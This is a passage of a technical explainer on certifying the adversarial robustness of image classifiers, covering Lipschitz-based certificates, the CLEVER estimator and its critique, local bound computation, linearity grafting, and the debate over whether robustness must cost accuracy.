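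The method requires an activation function whose slope is continuous and never decreases. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so Hein and Andriushchenko used softplus, (1/10) log(1 + e^(10t)), a smooth approximation that differs from ReLU by at most 0.07. Weng and colleagues later extended the theorem to ReLU networks.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows how the bound can be loose. Let the units compute softplus(x) and softplus(−x), where softplus(x) = log(1 + e^(10x))/10, and let the winning class's lead be the first minus the second. This difference equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, and the input x = 0.5 is 0.5 from the boundary. Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, softplus(x) is steepest at 0.9, where its slope is almost 1, and softplus(−x) is steepest at 0.1, where its slope has size 0.27. The bound is the sum of these two sizes, 1.27, although no single point has both slopes.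 The largest radius it can certify is therefore about 0.40, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.5.

### Penalising differences between gradients

A certificate grows when the leads are large and the cross-Lipschitz constants small. Training with cross-entropy already enlarges the leads, so Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty on the slopes, which they call cross-Lipschitz regularisation. For n training images x_i and K classes, the penalty is

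Ω = (1/nK²) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂².

The penalty is a proxy for the quantity in the theorem. The theorem uses the steepest gradient anywhere in a ball, but the penalty uses only the gradient at the training image, and it averages over all pairs of classes instead of taking the worst-case rival class.

Hein and Andriushchenko write that minimising the loss and the penalty together "automatically enforces robustness". This is too strong, because a score can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away. The NIPS reviewer reported finding adversarial examples even where the gradient was small. That is consistent with the theorem, which requires the slope to stay small throughout the ball. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang warn that defences which shrink the gradient only at the training points tend to leave sharp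 curvature nearby.

Raghunathan and colleagues applied the same integral to ℓ∞ changes, also in a network with one hidden layer, but trained against an upper bound on the gradient over the whole ball. Their MNIST network had an error of 4.2% on unaltered images, and they proved that no ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 could raise it above 35%. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so its gradient is constant there. Croce and colleagues trained such a network to keep the edges of these regions away from the training images, so that the gradient at an image stays the same for some distance around it.

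### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with 1,024 hidden units. They compared their penalty with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained every network in three ways: on the plain images, on randomly rotated and cropped copies, and with adversarial examples replacing half of each batch.

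For each network, they averaged two ℓ2 distances over the test images. The first was the certificate, which is a lower bound on the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The second was the size of the change that an attack needed, which is an upper bound on that smallest change. The attack used the gradients at the image to approximate the scores as linear functions, then searched for a point on the network's actual decision boundary. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes neither distance.

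On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty raised both bounds, with test errors similar to or better than those of the other methods. Adversarial training also raised both, but rotating and cropping the images did not. On CIFAR-10, when training included the altered copies, the penalty did well on test error and against the attack but did not significantly improve the certificates. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that such a simple network classifies CIFAR-10 too poorly for the penalty to help. On a dataset of German traffic signs, dropout gave clearly better accuracy than the penalty and resisted the attack about as well.

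They also tested kernel classifiers on MNIST, which score an image by its similarity to each training image. Hein and Andriushchenko report these averages:

| Kernel classifier | Test error | Certificate (lower bound) | Attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 |
| Standard regularisation | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regularisation | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 |

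The two bounds rank the classifiers differently. Attacks needed the largest perturbations to fool the cross-Lipschitz version, but the standard version had the largest certificates. The upper bounds from the attacks are between 33 and 69 times the certified lower bounds, so we can't tell from them which classifier is most robust. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute this gap to the certificates, since their kernel bound treats each term of a long sum separately. For the neural networks, they describe the two bounds as "not too far away" from each other.

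For one handwritten 1, the attack needed an ℓ2 change of 1.2 to alter the label of the network with weight decay, 1.1 for dropout and 2.6 for the cross-Lipschitz network. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that the altered image for the cross-Lipschitz network lies between a 1 and an 8, so the new label is reasonable. But in captions to further examples in the full version of the paper, they describe the changes as too small to justify the new label for all the neural networks, including the cross-Lipschitz one.

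Among neural networks, the penalty gave the largest improvement on a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, but the evidence for this improvement is also the weakest. The attack needed perturbations two to three times larger than with weight decay or dropout, though accuracy was slightly worse and training took ten times as long. There was no certificate for a network this deep, so the only improvement was in the attack's upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The attack relied on the gradient at the image, which the penalty shrinks, so some of the improvement may reflect a weaker attack.

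### Local bounds against global ones

Hein and Andriushchenko also computed certificates from a global constant. For one hidden layer, the slope of the lead can never exceed ‖a‖₂ times the largest factor by which the hidden weights can stretch an input. This number needs computing only once for each pair of classes and then serves for every image. The table shows the global certificate as a fraction of the local one, averaged over the test images:

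| Regulariser | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local certificates were larger in every case, by a factor of up to about eight. On MNIST they were modestly larger for the unregularised network and much larger for the one trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, probably because the penalty flattens the scores around the data but does little to reduce their slope elsewhere.

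The paper attributes the gap to the shape of an ideal robust classifier, whose scores are nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes. Suppose the lead is 1 throughout one class, −1 throughout the other, and changes at a slope of 20 across a strip 0.1 wide. For an input 1 unit from the boundary, the global certificate is 1/20, or 0.05. The local constant is zero for any ball around the input that stays outside the strip, so the local certificate is 0.95.

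This is a good reason to use local bounds on a network that already has such scores, but it does not show that a robust classifier must have such scores. The signed distance to the same boundary gives the same labels with a global Lipschitz constant of 1. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) later proved that global bounds can in principle certify the same points, if one can choose a different network.

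The table also compares two computed bounds, not the true constants. In the network with two hidden units, the true slope is 1 both locally and globally, but the global formula gives a bound of 2. Its certificate is therefore 0.25, while the local formula's is 0.40. Some of the measured gap may come from the looseness of the global formula, though it is hard to say how much. Local bounds have still kept an advantage on existing networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports certificates on an MNIST network that average 6.14 times those from a trivial bound.

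### Why the method stopped at one hidden layer

The theorem holds at any depth, but the gradient is harder to bound in deeper networks. With one hidden layer, each unit gives one path from the input to a score, so 1,024 units make about a million pairs of paths. A second layer of the same size would raise the number of paths to about a million and the number of pairs to about a trillion. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the calculation has to treat almost every path separately, so the amount of computation grows rapidly with depth.

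Using the global constant would avoid this problem, but they expected it to be far too coarse for deep networks, because it already gave much weaker bounds with one hidden layer. They left tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem. Within a year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues computed certificates for networks of up to seven layers in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018).

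## Finding the slope around an input in deep networks

To apply Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem to networks with more than one hidden layer, some researchers estimate the largest slope in a ball around the input by sampling the slope at many points. Others compute a provable upper bound on the slope in that ball.

The largest sampled slope can be too low but never too high, because sampling finds only slopes that occur somewhere. The same is true when Yang and colleagues search for steep slopes by following gradients. An upper bound tends to be too high. Suppose the winning class leads by 2 and the steepest slope in a ball of radius 1 is 10, which certifies a radius of 0.2. A sampled estimate of 4 would give 0.5, although an attack might succeed at 0.3. An upper bound of 40 would give 0.05, which is correct but a quarter of what the exact slope certifies.

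### Why exact computation is intractable

A ReLU network is linear wherever its pattern of active and inactive units stays the same. Finding the exact constant requires finding the steepest pattern that occurs in the ball, and 100 units can have up to about 10^30 patterns. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* credits Virmaux and Scaman (2018) with proving that the problem is NP-hard.

A simple network built from any connected graph, meaning a set of points joined by edges, shows where the difficulty comes from. Each edge has a direction, and the network has one input per edge and one ReLU per point. Each input enters the ReLU at the start of its edge with weight 1 and the ReLU at the end with weight −1, and the score is the sum of the ReLUs' outputs.

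An edge's two weights cancel if both its ends are active, and neither counts if both are inactive, so the gradient's entry for that edge is 1 or −1 when exactly one end is active and 0 otherwise. The squared ℓ2 length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between active and inactive points. Since every split of the points into two non-empty groups occurs at some input, even in a tiny ball around zero, the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the largest number of edges that any split can cut. Finding that number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for computing exact Lipschitz constants would also solve maximum cut.

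For a triangle, no split cuts more than two edges, so the constant is √2, about 1.41. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper bound of 3. This method works because, as Luo and colleagues prove, the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts.

Jordan and Dimakis compute exact Lipschitz constants using a mixed-integer program, where some variables must be whole numbers, in this case those that indicate which ReLUs are active. The search can take exponentially long in the worst case, so it suits small networks.

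### How CLEVER estimates the slope

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng and colleagues proposed a sampled score called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. It works as follows:

1. Choose a rival class j, and let g be the winning class's lead over it.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around the image. Compute the gradient of g at each point and measure its length in the dual norm.
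3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 lengths.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 such maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper endpoint, a, as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
6. Divide the lead g(x) by a, and cap the result at R.

This gives a score for one rival class. Weng and colleagues repeat the procedure for each rival class and take the smallest result as the overall score.

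Step 5 is there because even 512,000 samples will probably miss the steepest point. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem says that if the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, as the slope of a Lipschitz function must. The probability that a maximum is below y is

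G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a,

where b and c set the scale and shape. Fitting the curve to the observed maxima gives an estimate of a, which can lie above all of them.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a proposed distribution. For each network, the reverse Weibull shape passed the test on close to 100% of images. This is only moderate support, because the test measures the fit where the samples lie, and the endpoint is outside that range.

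The extrapolation is harder because almost all random points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface. Weng and colleagues used a ball of radius R = 5 and treated an ImageNet photograph as 150,528 numbers. Fewer than one in three million random points in that ball is closer to the centre than 4.9995 in the ℓ2 norm. Attacks found label changes at distances below 1, so the sampling almost never measures the slope between a photograph and its nearest decision boundary.

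### CLEVER scores and attacks on ImageNet

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, using up to 100 images for each. The strongest ℓ2 attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. With a random rival class as the target, the results were:

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average attack distance | Images with score above attack distance |
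|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

The averages look good, but for nearly a quarter of the Inception-v3 images the score exceeded the distance of a successful attack, so it was not a valid lower bound. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small.

The scores were worse for some of the smaller networks, where they exceeded the attack distance. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average attack distance was 0.262. For an MNIST network whose ReLUs stop rising at a fixed cap, the average score against random targets was 2.565 and the attack distance was 1.923. A capped ReLU is flat at both ends, so many of the sampled gradients may have been small.

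CLEVER is still a large improvement on Wood and Zhang's 1996 estimator, which was designed for functions of one variable. The older method measures slopes between pairs of sampled points, but the line between two random points in a high-dimensional ball rarely runs in the steepest direction. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it implied an average safe distance of 2.497, compared with 0.146 for CLEVER, while attacks succeeded at 0.372.

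In the ℓ∞ norm, no ImageNet score exceeded an attack distance, but the average scores were only about a fifth or a sixth of the best average attack distances. It is hard to tell whether the attacks were weak or the scores were too low.

### Goodfellow's staircase

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) constructed a case in which the sampled slope is completely misleading. A staircase function placed in front of a fragile network rounds each input value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. An 8-bit image already has only these values, so the network works as before and is about as easy to fool.

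The staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network's outputs as constant and gives the network the highest possible score, R.

A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions. Goodfellow addresses this by replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. A sampled point is less likely to land on a ramp if the ramps are narrower.

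In high dimensions, the ramps must be extremely narrow for CLEVER's samples to miss them. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration take up a fifth of each step. With 3,072 input values, about 614 would be on a ramp at a typical sampled point, so the gradient would not vanish. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of an ImageNet photograph contain about 77 billion values, so the ramps would have to fill much less than one part in 77 billion of each step. The mathematical argument still holds, since a Lipschitz function can have ramps this steep. The true constant would then be enormous and the correct certificate almost zero, while CLEVER would return a score of 5.

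Goodfellow's more practical worry is that something similar could happen by accident. When a sigmoid unit's input is far from zero, its slope can be so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The user then gets a high score with no warning, and cannot tell a robust network from a failed measurement. Goodfellow's overall objection is that the score only estimates a bound and does not prove one.

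### The reply from CLEVER's authors

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their own network works. If the network begins with a staircase function that rounds the input, they can round the sampled image as usual but compute the gradient as though the rounding were not there. This technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, came from work on breaking defences that hide gradients.

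They tested it on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier with 121 layers, using 100 images and skipping any that the network misclassified. With random targets, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network. It fell to 0.262 when they cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and to 0.278 when they compressed the images as JPEGs. Neither transformation raised the score, so the correction worked in these two cases.

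The reply deals with the staircase when the user knows it is there, which Goodfellow had already said might be possible, but gives no way to detect a hidden one. Ignoring the rounding can also hide real fragility. For example, cutting a value to 3 bits turns brightness level 31 into 0 but leaves level 32 unchanged. A one-level change in the image then becomes a 32-level change inside the network, but the corrected gradient treats it as a change of one.

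Weng and colleagues also derived a certificate that uses curvature, for networks whose scores can be differentiated twice. Let b be the length of the gradient at the image, and let A be the largest rate at which the gradient can change within the ball. After a change δ, the lead is at least g(x) − b‖δ‖ − A‖δ‖²/2. This stays positive up to a radius of

(−b + √(b² + 2A·g(x)))/A,

again capped at R. In an earlier example the lead was 2 and the slope bound within radius R was 2 + 4R, which gave a certificate of 0.5. If the slope is 2 at the image and grows at a rate of at most 4, the new formula gives 0.62, because it doesn't charge the steepest slope for the whole journey. In practice they had to estimate A by sampling too, so the result was another estimate. On a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the average score from 0.024 to 0.026 for runner-up targets but lowered it from 0.049 to 0.036 for random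 ones.

### Finding the ReLUs that can switch

A guaranteed bound has to cover every point in the ball, including the ones that sampling misses. The usual method computes a range for each ReLU's input over the ball. If the range is entirely positive, the unit's slope is 1 throughout the ball, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. Only a unit whose range includes zero can switch between the two slopes, so the bound has to allow for any slope from 0 to 1.

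Suppose three ReLUs receive inputs of 2, −1.5 and 0.1 at an image, and each input changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The winning class's lead is the sum of their outputs, weighted by 1, 4 and 1. Without knowing which units are active, we can only bound the lead's slope by 6. Within a radius of 0.5, the first unit stays active, the second stays inactive, and only the third can switch, so the slope is at most 2. If the lead is 1, the certified radius grows from 0.17 to 0.5. At a radius of 1.6, the second unit can switch as well, and the bound returns to 6.

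In a deep network, the range of a unit's input depends on everything before it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* therefore works forwards, one layer at a time:

1. Bound how fast each unit's input can change as the image changes.
2. Multiply this by the radius of the ball, which gives a range on either side of the unit's value at the image.
3. Work out which slopes the activation function can have in that range.
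4. Use those slopes to bound the units in the next layer.

The paper uses semidefinite programs, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, to combine the layers. This gives a tighter bound than multiplying the layers' largest stretches, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Earlier methods used a single program for the whole network, which required too much computation as depth grew. The new method solves one small program per layer, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers.

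### How tight the bounds become

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tested its tightest variant on a 30-layer network with random weights, five inputs and 128 units per layer. The units were leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. Multiplying the layers' stretches gave an upper bound of 3.07 × 10^10. The local bounds were:

| Radius of the ball | Upper bound on the local constant |
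|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 |

The length of the gradient at the centre, 0.0015, is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant in every ball. At the smallest radius the upper bound is also 0.0015, so this is the exact constant to the precision reported. The sudden drop in the upper bound between radii 1/5 and 1/25 probably occurs because almost no units can switch in the smaller ball, which makes the network nearly linear there.

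Tighter bounds take longer to compute. For a random network with 70 layers of 120 units, the tightest variant needed about 24 minutes on a laptop and gave a bound of 4,764. A variant that replaces the optimisation with a formula took 3.4 seconds and gave a bound of 28 million.

These methods cover feedforward networks, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* names convolutional and residual networks as the natural next step. Transformers are harder because their attention layers multiply inputs by one another. For example, a simplified attention layer might take three numbers and replace each with a weighted average of all three, where the weights are the softmax of that number's products with each of them. When the inputs are 0, t and −t, the slope of the first output with respect to the first input is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. The slope grows without limit as t increases,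 so this layer has no global Lipschitz constant and can only be bounded over a limited region.

### Local bounds and failures under attack

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* also compared its bounds with the results of attacks on two MNIST networks. Both had three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% accuracy. One had standard training, and the other had an added penalty on the gradients of its scores. For each radius, the table gives the average bound over 20 images and the share of test images on which an ℓ2 attack succeeded:

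| Radius | Bound, standard | Bound, regularised | Failures, standard | Failures, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The regularised network has the smaller bound and the lower failure rate at every radius, and the paper concludes that the bounds capture robustness. But the differences in the bounds are not proportional to the differences in the failure rates. At radius 1/256, the regularised network's bound is less than half the other's, but the failure rates are almost the same, and most of the failures are probably images that the networks misclassify even without perturbation. At radius 1/2, its failure rate is less than half the other's, but its bound is only 24% lower.

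At radius 1/2, the bound is the same for all 20 images to at least four significant figures, so it cannot show which images are fragile. The comparison covers only two networks and does not include their margins, so it is weak evidence that a lower slope caused the lower failure rate.

The certified radii are still much smaller than a radius at which most attacks fail. For the regularised network, the average certified radius was 0.012, even with the best ball chosen for each image. Attacks with a radius of 0.5, about 40 times larger, failed on almost 96% of the test images. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within that radius, but a gap this large suggests that the certificates miss most of the network's robustness.

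### Training networks that are easier to bound

Another approach is to change the network so that the bounds become tighter. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts a trainable cap on each ReLU. A unit whose input stays above the cap throughout the ball then has a slope of zero, just like one whose input stays below zero. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) reports that this tightened the local bounds and improved certified robustness. Flat regions can mislead a sampled estimate, but they help here because the method counts a unit as flat only after proving that it is flat throughout the ball.

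Han and Kim instead use a technique called linearity grafting, which puts straight lines in place of some of the ReLUs that can switch. To bound a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 3, a typical verifier uses a straight line from 0 at the lower end to 3 at the upper end. At an input of 0, the line gives 0.75 but the ReLU outputs 0, and this error spreads to later layers. The grafted units are already straight lines, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them.

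Chen and colleagues introduced grafting in 2022 and chose units that could often switch but mattered little to the output. Han and Kim favour the units that contribute most to the error. They multiply the width of each unit's range by the size of its outgoing weight, so a range of −1 to 3 with a weight of 0.5 scores 2. After grafting, they fine-tune the network on adversarial examples. They report these results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ allowance of 2/255:

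| Training | Local constant | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 65.95 | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| Certified training | 20.82 | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |

Two newer certified training methods reached higher certified accuracy than grafting on this network (57.0% and 58.3%) at about the same ordinary accuracy. Training with them took about three hours, compared with 39 minutes for a basic version of grafting.

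Han and Kim state a lemma that grafting with a slope of at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant, but this is too strong. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, so its constant is 0. Grafting a line of slope 1/2 in place of the first ReLU gives a function with slope 1/2 below zero and −1/2 above it, which raises the constant to 1/2. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* proves the safer claim that narrowing the range of slopes a unit can have never increases the paper's computed bound.

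The choice of units seems to matter less than the theory implies. When Han and Kim grafted the lowest-scoring units instead of the highest-scoring ones, the local Lipschitz constant rose from 16.63 to 17.49 and certified accuracy fell from 52.0% to 51.7%. Most of the improvement must come from something both versions share, such as the grafting itself, the fine-tuning or the removal of small weights.

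Grafting cut the local constant fourfold, but the network could have become either more or less robust. Certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy, rose from 36.7% to 52.0%, while accuracy under attack, an upper bound, fell from 63.0% to 56.4%. These bounds are approximate because the certified figures come from only the first 1,000 test images. On a network with 17 million parameters, certified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy under attack fell from 74.1% to 55.8%. Grafting clearly makes robustness easier to prove, but some of the original robustness may have been lost.

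## Image classes that lie far apart and the smooth classifier they allow

Networks trained to be robust usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images. Linearity grafting, for example, made a CIFAR-10 network easier to certify but less accurate. Yang and colleagues argue that this loss is not inherent in the images. They measured how far apart the classes lie in four standard datasets, and proved that when classes are this far apart, there is a classifier with smooth scores that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

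### Measuring the gap between classes

A dataset is r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. The factor of 2 keeps the balls of radius r around those inputs from overlapping. If two inputs of different classes are less than 2r apart, the point halfway between them is within r of both, and any label a classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of them.

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) turn this observation into a formula for the lowest robust error any classifier can reach. For a finite dataset with two classes of equal size, this error is computed by pairing off as many conflicting inputs as possible, using each input only once. The best classifier makes a robust error on exactly one input per pair. If no inputs conflict, the lowest possible error is zero.

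Yang and colleagues looked for conflicts in the ℓ∞ norm. For each training image they found the nearest training image with a different label, and they did the same for each test image against the training set. Their search was exact, so the minimum for CIFAR-10 covers more than a billion pairs of differently labelled training images. In the table, r is half the smaller of the two separations:

| Dataset | Usual ε | Training to training | Test to training | r | r/ε |
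|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes. In all four datasets, r is larger than the usual ε, though only slightly for SVHN.

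The last two rows leave out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another very noisy pair includes an obvious labelling mistake. Restricted ImageNet has three images that appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more that are very noisy. With the duplicates left in, the separation would be zero, and no classifier could label both copies correctly. But removing three of SVHN's 73,257 training images has only a tiny effect on the best possible accuracy.

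A separation of 0.212 is 54 brightness levels out of 255. In the ℓ∞ norm, two images are at least that far apart if any one of their 3,072 colour values differs by 54 levels or more. This is a weak requirement, and most pairs of photographs from the same class would probably meet it too.

### A classifier built from distances

Let X_i be the set of all inputs of class i, and let dist(x, X_i) be the distance from x to the nearest of them. Yang and colleagues give class i the score

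f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i)/r

and pick the class with the smallest score. If the classes are r-separated, this classifier is correct on every input and robust there with radius r. The proof has three steps:

1. As with the signed distance, moving from x to x′ changes the distance to X_i by at most ‖x − x′‖, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
2. An input of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. Its own score is 0 and the others are at least 2, so the margin is at least 2.
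3. With m = 2 and L = 1/r, the certificate m/(2L) is r.

(As before, a tie is possible at a distance of exactly r.)

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 5 and 9. The closest points of different classes are 1 and 5, so r = 2 and each score is half a distance:

| Input | Score for A | Score for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | A |
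| 3 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | B |

The boundary is at 3, which is 2 away from each of the closest points. The point at 9 has a margin of 4 and so a certificate of 4, but it is 6 away from the boundary.

Dividing by r only rescales the scores, so it affects neither the labels nor the certificates.

The theorem guarantees only a locally Lipschitz function, but step 1 works for any two points, so the scores are also globally Lipschitz with constant 1/r. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, a blog post about the same work, calls global smoothness too strict and recommends local smoothness. That may be good advice for training, but the theorem doesn't support it.

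One can also prove, without using slopes, that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Because the classes are separated, balls of radius slightly less than r around inputs of different classes do not overlap, so one can give each ball the label of its centre and label everything else arbitrarily. The theorem adds that some such classifier has smooth scores. Robustness and smoothness are related in the same way in the signed distance construction.

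### An earlier construction

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already proved a similar result for a finite dataset with two classes. They assume that differently labelled points are more than c apart, and define a score that is 1 at each positive example and −1 at each negative one, and changes linearly to zero at a distance of c/2. The score's Lipschitz constant is 2/c, and every data point keeps its label under perturbations smaller than c/2. Setting c = 2r gives the same constant, 1/r, and the same radius, r, as the later theorem.

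The two functions differ away from the data. In the example on the line, the distance-based classifier labels an input at 12 as B because B's point at 9 is nearest. The earlier score is zero there, so it gives no label. Huster and colleagues say that their function would probably generalise poorly, and they use it only to show that a small Lipschitz constant does not in principle prevent strong certificates.

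They also measured distances, but instead of the minimum they reported the distance that 95% of images exceed. In the ℓ∞ norm it was 0.980 for MNIST and 0.392 for CIFAR-10, so for most images the possible radius is considerably larger than the worst-case r. Béthune and colleagues later proved that if two classes are separated, a 1-Lipschitz neural network, not just some 1-Lipschitz function, can tell them apart without error.

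### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness predated the separation measurements. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The training methods could have been at fault. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave an example in which no training method could avoid the trade-off.

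In this example, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the many other features is weak, equal to a small multiple of y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and a multiplier of 0.03, each one is almost useless alone, but their average is 0.03y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

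An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average is then typically −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. The first feature is 1 or −1, so the perturbation cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has a standard accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both:

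1. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. The first feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, and the classifier makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs. It must therefore get at least four fifths of the misleading cases right, by following the weak features.
2. Now take an input whose first feature is correct and shift its weak features. The result has the same distribution as the misleading cases.
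3. The classifier follows the weak features again, and this time it is wrong at least four fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the first feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). For example, if p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% accuracy has robust accuracy of at most 76%.

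Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example are not separated. The noise is unbounded and the first feature is sometimes wrong, so inputs of opposite classes can be arbitrarily close together. Both theorems are correct, and the disagreement is about which one describes real images.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that human vision, though accurate and hard to fool, doesn't settle whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, current networks may still depend on such features and lose accuracy when training removes them.

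Even when classes are separated, whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on ε. In the example on the line, they do not conflict for any ε below 2. At ε = 5, a classifier that labels all four points correctly can be robust only at 9, because every other point has one of the opposite class within distance 5. A classifier that mislabels the point at 5 as A can be robust at both 0 and 1. This lowers accuracy from 100% to 75% but raises robust accuracy from 25% to 50%.

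Béthune and colleagues take roughly this middle position. For a given accuracy, robustness can increase up to a point, beyond which further gains reduce accuracy. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) still cites theoretical work on both sides of the dispute.

### Separated samples from overlapping classes

The theorem applies to every input a class could produce, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any close pairs of inputs from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible there.

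The example of Tsipras and colleagues tests this argument well because its classes are known to overlap. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from it, with 10,000 weak features as above. Two inputs are within ℓ∞ distance 4 only if none of their features differ by more than 4. Because of the noise, the chance that the sample contains even one such pair is below one in a hundred billion. The sample would therefore appear r-separated with r of at least 2, more than 30 times the perturbation of 0.06. Yet on new inputs, no classifier with 99% accuracy can have a robust accuracy above 19%.

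In high dimensions, random noise alone can keep every pair of inputs far apart, so a sample can be separated even when a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The separation of CIFAR-10 shows that some function labels those particular images robustly, but it is poor evidence about images outside the dataset.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that real classes overlap. A photograph loses information, so the same picture might show a cat or the back of a dog. They note that when several people label CIFAR-10, they disagree on over a third of the images. Some of those disagreements may be careless mistakes, but if even a few reflect real ambiguity, the true classes are not separated at any r.

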